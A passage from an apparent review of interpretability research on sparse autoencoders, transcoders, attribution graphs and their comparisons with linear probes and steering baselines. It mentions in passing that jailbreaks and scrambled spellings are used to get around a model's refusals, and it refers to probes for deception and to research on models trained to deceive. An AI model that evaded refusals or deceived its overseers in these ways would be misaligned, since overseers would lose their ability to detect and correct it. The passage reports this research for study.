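Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, no neurons remain between one layer's latents and the next layer's. Let dᵢ be the decoder column of an earlier latent and wⱼ the encoder row of a later one. On a given token, the earlier latent directly adds

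zᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ)

to the later latent's reading. The first factor depends on the text, but the second is a fixed property of the weights. If the dot product is 0.5 and the earlier latent has strength 4, it adds 2. Researchers can also take the dot product of wⱼ with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, to see which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

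To check whether this information was enough to understand a latent, the team tried to work out what some latents responded to without reading any text that activated them. For one latent in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the connections led back to an opening bracket, surnames, years and a semicolon. The team guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it confirmed this.

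Transcoders seemed to be no worse than autoencoders. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, raters found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as autoencoders at the same sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

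The fixed connections were less informative in large dictionaries. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so almost any two have some overlap, including pairs that are never active together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of a latent's strongest fixed connections were to apparently unrelated latents.

### Crosscoders

Circuits built layer by layer also contain a lot of repetition. A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers after the model computes it, and each layer's dictionary has its own copy. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which three features become 13 latents, and most of the arrows between them show only that a feature is still present.

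Their crosscoder computes one code from several layers and uses it to rebuild all of them:

z = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + c)

x_hatₗ = bₗ + Dₗz for each layer l

A crosscoder latent can have a different direction at each layer, and in an 18-layer model the directions drifted considerably across layers. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders, but it needed about twice as much compute as they did to reach the same loss.

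The x's can also come from two different models. The group trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Nearly all the latents were shared, and between four and five thousand were specific to each model. Some of these made sense, but the group could not immediately interpret most of them. It called the results very preliminary.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

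In March 2025 Anthropic combined these ideas in the cross-layer transcoder, described by Ameisen and colleagues. Each latent takes input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that successive layers amplify. For a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer.

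The group trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing all the MLPs with the predicted outputs gives what the group calls a replacement model. With 10 million latents, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, the group used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. It did not report this figure for Haiku. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million latents and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

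The replacement model goes wrong half the time, so the group corrects it for each prompt it studies. The group adds back the reconstruction error at every layer and token, and copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. These corrections guarantee that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

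An attribution graph maps this corrected model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. Each edge's weight is the amount one node adds directly to another, as in the transcoder formula above, plus whatever travels through the copied attention patterns. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

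### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained groups of latents for Dallas, Texas and the word "capital", as well as a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capitals and a "say Austin" group that promotes the word "Austin". The Dallas group activated the Texas group, although the prompt never mentions Texas. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activated "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have worked out the answer through Texas and recalled it directly at the same time.

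The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by pushing groups of latents below zero. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital.

The most convincing test replaced the latents for one state with those for another. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a corresponding group of latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas latents had merely accompanied a memorised answer, replacing them should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

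These tests are not fully independent of the graph, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects on latents before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

Some results from the same method surprised the researchers. When Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

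### What the graphs leave out

The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they show only a small part of what the model was doing.

The largest omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the interesting step, in which the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also failed to show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right option.

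*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to account for attention. An attention score is a product of two terms, one from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. If each term is a sum over features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally case, the important pair would be "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". But with 100 active latents at each token, every two tokens have 10,000 pairs, and each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) weights them differently. The abstract of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, still describes tools for explaining attention as lacking.

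Other gaps come from the transcoders. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the group could not trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also omit inactive latents. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar name switches them off. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer requires knowing why those latents were inactive.

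A graph can also misrepresent how the model works. Suppose feature A always causes feature B at layer 2, and B causes C at layer 5. A cross-layer transcoder can use the latent for A to predict the MLP outputs at both layers, without a latent for B. The sparsity penalty favours this for much the same reason that it favours absorption, but the graph then shows A causing C directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their method could hide steps in this way. A 2026 critique by Lange and colleagues, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), focuses on this incentive.

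Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the corrected replacement model matched the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of them.

For safety work, the low success rate matters most. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues warned that an inspection could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing is only modest evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic has since used attribution graphs in some of its examinations of models before release.

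### Open tools and replications

Outside researchers could soon try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free code library, which participants in the company's fellowship programme had built with Decode Research. The website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without running code. EleutherAI released a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

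Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath joined researchers from these organisations and Google DeepMind in reviewing the results. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The replications reproduced many of Anthropic's findings and generally gave sensible graphs, with some uninterpretable parts. However, the models were small and most of the discoveries were minor. Cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary ones, though not dramatically, even with the same number of parameters.

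Transcoders, like autoencoders, can fit a model more closely without explaining it better. The teams fine-tuned one set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This shrank the gap by about 40%, but the share of influence in the graphs that they could trace to the prompt rather than to errors fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The review also raised a problem that larger dictionaries may not solve. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show neither the helix nor the trigonometry. They contain many separate latents for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

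Much of the later work aims to reduce the manual labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of latents, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to describe them. A team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention units, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Others have traced circuits through the model's own neurons instead of transcoders, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

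## Comparisons with simpler methods, 2025 and after

A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B has about 3,600 weights and can often be trained on a few hundred labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents for the same layer has about 940 million weights and is trained on billions of tokens. Before 2025, few researchers had checked whether sparse autoencoders do practical tasks better than simpler methods. Three studies compared them in the first months of that year, and the simpler methods usually did better.

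### Detection on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations. They expected latents to help most when the training data were poor. If each latent stands for one concept, a probe that reads only a few latents has less chance to learn accidental patterns.

The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. It ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. It trained five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the raw activations. For the SAE probes, it ranked the Gemma Scope latents by how much their average strength differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those.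 It scored each probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking).

When many probes are tried on each dataset, an SAE probe will do best on some datasets by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, and scored that choice on separate test data. It did this first with only the raw-activation probes and then with the SAE probes added. By this test, SAE latents are useful only if adding their probes raises the test score.

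With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Imbalance: positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Label noise: the team flipped up to half of the training labels. This also spoils the validation data, so it compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
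- Shift: on eight datasets the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because the team had translated them or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

On average, the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise. Under distribution shift, they often did worse than logistic regression.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the team translated them into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet worked in several languages, but users can't assume that other latents will.

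Fixes to the training method made little difference to the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, from the original ReLU autoencoder to Matryoshka. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Why earlier wins shrank

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw-activation probes at detecting misuse related to biology. To cover the whole prompt, they took the highest value across tokens of each latent for the SAE probes and of each activation coordinate for the baseline. Taking the highest value suits latents much better than coordinates, because a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning.

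Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that can also read the whole prompt. If x_t is the activation at token t, its score is

score = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + …

where the weights a_t are a softmax over the values q · x_t. Training chooses both directions: q determines which tokens count, and v measures the property on those tokens.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt and the baselines could not, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use it too.

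The same thing happened with finding errors in datasets. One latent that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences the latent was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression on raw activations had also picked out the suspicious sentences.

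In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team could also find this without latents, by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a commentary on the project, describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

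Some later results disagree. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers using latents did well on safety-related data, but compared these classifiers only with raw-activation probes on the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, since the two projects also used different latents and classifiers. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, has reported an advantage for SAE probes in a live product.

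### Harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a closer study of one task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful and ordinary requests and included four jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals.

The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and included two new jailbreaks. Some prompts looked harmful but were not, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked the model only to list synonyms for its key words.

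A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected sparse probes to generalise better than dense ones.

The researchers suspected that the dictionaries lacked concepts specific to conversation because they had been trained on ordinary text and not the chat model's own replies. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new dictionaries on it from scratch gave similar results.

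The team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to see whether the dictionaries had lost relevant information. On familiar test data, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. Some of the information that helps a probe generalise was therefore in the reconstruction error.

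Besides missing information, another problem may be that harmful intent depends on many concepts, and partly on the values of whoever labelled the data, so even a perfect dictionary might not capture it in a few latents. A dictionary may also contain latents for both misleading and genuine cues, and a sparse probe won't necessarily select the genuine ones.

The comparison is slightly unfair to latents because one of them exposed a flaw in the data, and fixing it also helped the linear probe. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team then removed this and similar cues. It doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although the methods of Kantamneni and colleagues might have revealed it.

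### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 chat models, and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the examples. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

One of the simplest competitors was difference-in-means. It computes a direction

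w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The dot product of an activation with w then serves as a detector, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model.

For steering, another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a response that contains the concept gets no credit if it is rated 0 for fluency or for following the instruction.

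| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | — | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | — |

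The sparse autoencoders' poor detection scores were mostly due to the automatic labels used to choose latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels, which came from Neuronpedia, tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the score to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. That score is less impressive than it looks, because counting words did almost as well. A language model had written the test passages to order, and they evidently contained obvious verbal clues.

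Better selection of latents did not improve steering. Difference-in-means steered better than latents but still far worse than prompting. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than difference-in-means. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the activation, but that direction is trained to make the desired responses more likely. Its score of 0.543 shows that the models had much better steering directions than those in the dictionary.

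Prompting has an advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That matters little to someone who just wants a model to mention a topic, but more to someone who wants control that users can't override with their own instructions. AxBench did not test for that kind of control.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this basic research a lower priority.

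Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cited the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench, and disappointing attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Latents had clearly outperformed other methods in only a few cases, mostly involving simple concepts or unusual settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team argued that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

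The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour, and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. It moved research time to comparing models before and after training, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic changed its priorities in 2026.

### Later evidence on steering

In the most direct challenge to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels had hidden what latents can do. They relabelled Gemma Scope latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs after removing rare tags and latents that looked unlikely to affect the output.

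On several of the eleven forums, the chosen latents steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly sampled latents, used with their Neuronpedia labels, performed about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had reported. Prompting still performed best.

The comparison with LoRA is loose, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested different concepts. Prompting also did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, which suggests the tags were easier to steer towards. The procedure searches a whole dictionary for the latents that best match some tag. The results show that a dictionary contains good steering directions, but someone who needs one particular concept may not find it among them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a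 product.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. It used 70 questions in each of 32 languages and scored each method from 0 to 100, combining the share of answers in the right language with their relevance. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on latents. Steering the model's own neurons scored 80.1. Telling the model which language to use scored 67.7 when the instruction was in English and 67.3 when it was in the target language.

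Scores varied widely between languages. Latents scored 85.4 for Chinese, more than either prompt, but only 10.0 for Japanese. Difference-in-means on raw activations beat both prompts in 26 languages but did much worse than both in Maltese and Tibetan, where it scored 15.6 and 8.5.

The gap of 42.2 points between raw activations and latents looks like a clear verdict on the autoencoder, but a little algebra shows why it isn't. Since x = b + Dz + e, where e is the reconstruction error, the difference between the averages for two languages is

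Δx = DΔz + Δe

The raw method pushes the model along Δx and the latent method pushes it along DΔz, so the two directions differ only by Δe, the part that the dictionary misses. If Δe is large, the autoencoder has lost information about language. The size of the push also differs. The raw method scales Δx to length one before multiplying by the chosen strength, while the latent method scales Δz to length one, and the decoder can then stretch or shrink it.

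Lamsiyah and colleagues point out further differences. Trained autoencoders existed for only five of the model's 32 layers, so the two methods had different layers to choose from. The best settings were at layer 20 for raw activations and layer 25 for latents. The latent method added the reconstruction error back in, so damage from replacing the activation with an imperfect copy can't explain the gap. The dictionary's training data may have covered some languages poorly. *CLaS-Bench* describes the latent method as working best at a strength of 15, the highest it tried, so a higher strength might have scored better. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues list the selected strength as 5.

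Despite these differences, the practical advice is still to try the raw direction before training a sparse autoencoder. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the autoencoder would require testing both methods at the same layer, with steering vectors of equal length.

The choice of prompt can matter as much as steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Li and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B by strengthening a circuit of sentiment latents. With one prompt, steering raised the model's F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, from 45.3 to 82.5. This was still below the 86.4 that the model scored with another prompt and no steering. Steering raised that score to 89.4.

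### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the main defence of autoencoders in *Position*, while accepting most of these results. They observe that every unfavourable test began with a concept that someone had already chosen. Detection and steering take a concept as input, but other tasks produce one as output, such as finding which properties of a headline make people click on it. The output concept is "unknown" only in the sense that nobody could have named it as the answer in advance. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines attract more clicks.

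Peng and colleagues also explain why SAE latents should be worse than raw activations for detecting known concepts. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. A probe trained on the activation can use any direction in it, while a probe trained on the latents can use only the information the SAE preserved. In discovery, the concepts aren't known in advance, so there is no target to train a probe on.

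This distinction fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known. It also changes which baseline is fair. For discovery, the simpler alternative is to give a language model a sample of the data and prompt it to describe any patterns.

Movva, Peng and colleagues made that comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method in three steps. An autoencoder turns each document's embedding, a vector that summarises the text, into a list of latents. A statistical model selects the latents that best predict the outcome, such as clicks. A language model then compares documents that activate each selected latent with documents that don't, and describes the difference.

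Movva and colleagues reported that their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods on real datasets, including news headlines and speeches in the US Congress. It also needed at most a tenth of the computation used by recent methods that rely entirely on a language model.

These findings show what predicts an outcome, not what causes it. A latent for tax cuts may predict a speaker's party only because one party spoke more often in a year when Congress debated taxes. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses this by letting the researcher specify other variables, such as the year, to account for when selecting latents. Searching thousands of latents also produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests each of 10,000 latents unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will look significant. *Interpretable Discovery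 from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore calls for statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

Researchers can compare datasets in much the same way, by running both through the same autoencoder and looking for latents that are more common in one than in the other. Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The colleagues included Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, members of the DeepMind team that had reduced its work on autoencoders. Using latents, they found larger differences than a language model did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. When they used latents to compare the answers of ten leading chat models, they found that Grok 4 was more likely than the others to clarify ambiguous questions.

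These uses only require the autoencoder to provide a large vocabulary of readable properties. It matters little whether the latents match the concepts of the underlying model, which experiments with random networks have called into question. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can even use a dictionary for one model to check the training data of another, because they are studying the data.

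Latents can also help with detection by showing what to look for. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used them to find linguistic signs of AI-written text, and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. Any such list needs checking for signs that only reflect how people collected the texts, such as the full stops in the dataset of ChatGPT's writing.

Researchers can test latents more strictly in biology, because they can compare a latent's behaviour with what is already known about molecules. In *InterPLM* (2025), Simon and Zou trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a Meta model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They found up to 2,548 interpretable latents in a layer, but at most 46 neurons that clearly matched a known biological concept.

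One latent responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also active on a protein whose entry in Swiss-Prot, a widely used database, lacked the pattern. Simon and Zou found the pattern listed for that protein in another database, InterPro, which confirmed the gap in Swiss-Prot. However, InterPro relies on conventional sequence-matching tools, so those tools had already found the pattern. The case is good evidence that latents can point to true facts nobody specified during training, but not that they can find facts other methods miss.

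### Pragmatic and open-ended research

In December 2025 the DeepMind team made a general argument for its change of course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a measurable task that would show progress on it. It advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning or training a probe, and to use more complicated ones only when those fail. The team still saw a place for curiosity-driven exploration, but wanted researchers to limit the time they spend on it before testing what they have learned.

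One objection to judging this research by practical tests is that basic science often has no immediate use. No practical test in 1996 would have shown that Olshausen and Field's theory of vision would one day help people study language models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, argued that the older goal of fully understanding how networks work is still worth pursuing. Gao pointed to progress in finding simpler circuits that account faithfully for a model's behaviour.

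A failed practical test is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues had said in March that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Researchers who abandon a method after such a test may be rejecting it over a task it was never suited to.

But researchers doing open-ended work have no known features to check against, so they still need another way to discover their mistakes. Readable labels and low reconstruction error had encouraged researchers for two years before anyone compared sparse autoencoders with well-tuned logistic regression on 113 probing tasks. A practical task can serve this purpose even if it isn't useful in itself, as long as a wrong idea about the model would produce a visibly worse result.

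## Whether the features belong to the model

Latents needn't match the model's own concepts to be useful for exploring a dataset, but tracing circuits requires a closer match. If a graph shows a Texas latent activating an Austin latent, the explanation holds only if the model itself computes with something like those two units. A dictionary might reveal such units, or it might divide the activations in whatever way lowers the autoencoder's loss, with people finding meanings for the pieces afterward.

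### Different random starts, different latents

If a model has one true set of features and the method finds it, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents, though possibly in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two such autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

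The two Pythia autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, 30% were shared. The two researchers then trained seven more autoencoders for the Pythia model, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unshared latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test, but the latent paired with it in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses readable latents that another run would have found.

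Disagreement depends on the method. Autoencoders with the original ReLU and penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and longer training increased agreement. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their latents, but not necessarily a smaller number. For example, 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, which may inflate the agreement between its dictionaries.

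It matters whether the latents that appear in only some training runs are important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They used a looser test, counting a latent as reappearing if another run had any latent with a similar decoder direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any.

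Deleting unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than deleting stable ones, even though the team deleted four times as many unstable latents. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents.

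The most informative result was that the unstable directions, though they rarely reappeared individually, together filled much the same part of the activation space in every run. The autoencoders seem to consistently detect something in that region but represent it with different directions each time.

### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts may have no natural axes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and the months around another. Each day corresponds to a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions to describe, so no single direction represents "day of the week".

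Suppose an autoencoder has three latents for the plane that contains such a circle, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point in the plane is a positive combination of at most two of these directions. A second autoencoder with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can represent the plane equally well. But each latent in one set is at least 60 degrees from every latent in the other, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so comparing the two sets latent by latent shows no overlap.

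The labels would also be odd. If Sunday is at 0 degrees and the other days are spaced evenly, then with the best codes, the first autoencoder's latent at 0 degrees is active from Friday to Tuesday, and the second's latent at 60 degrees is active from Saturday to Wednesday. These descriptions would accurately predict when the latents are active, but the model doesn't need to have either concept.

With more latents, an autoencoder could give each day its own latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing work by Bhalla and colleagues, distinguish these two ways of representing a curved surface. A group of latents can jointly span the whole surface, or each latent can cover a small patch. In both cases researchers need to study the latents as a group, because a list of separately labelled latents does not show the surface's shape.

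### Random networks and random dictionaries

Readable labels have been the main reason to believe in latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels also appear when a model's weights are randomised. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. For each autoencoder, they used a Llama model to describe 100 latents and then used the same model to run the fuzzing test on those descriptions.

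The scores from trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest. As a further control, the team fed a trained model fresh noise in place of a token's vector each time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Several autoencoders in that control found a latent for "small" or "tasks", probably because a random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz. This changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse code z unchanged, so the sparsity comes from the text.

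Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they counted how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. In trained models this number rose with depth, while in random ones the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and also matched their descriptions well. The group argues that a good average score does not prove that autoencoders have found something the model learned, without claiming that they never do. Earlier researchers studying chess, where the data are less obviously sparse, had found that autoencoders recovered far more from trained networks than from random ones.

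Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and handicapped some of them. One kind had a decoder fixed at random directions. Another had a fixed random encoder. A "soft-frozen" kind could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results below are for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

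| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detection with one latent | Editing one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
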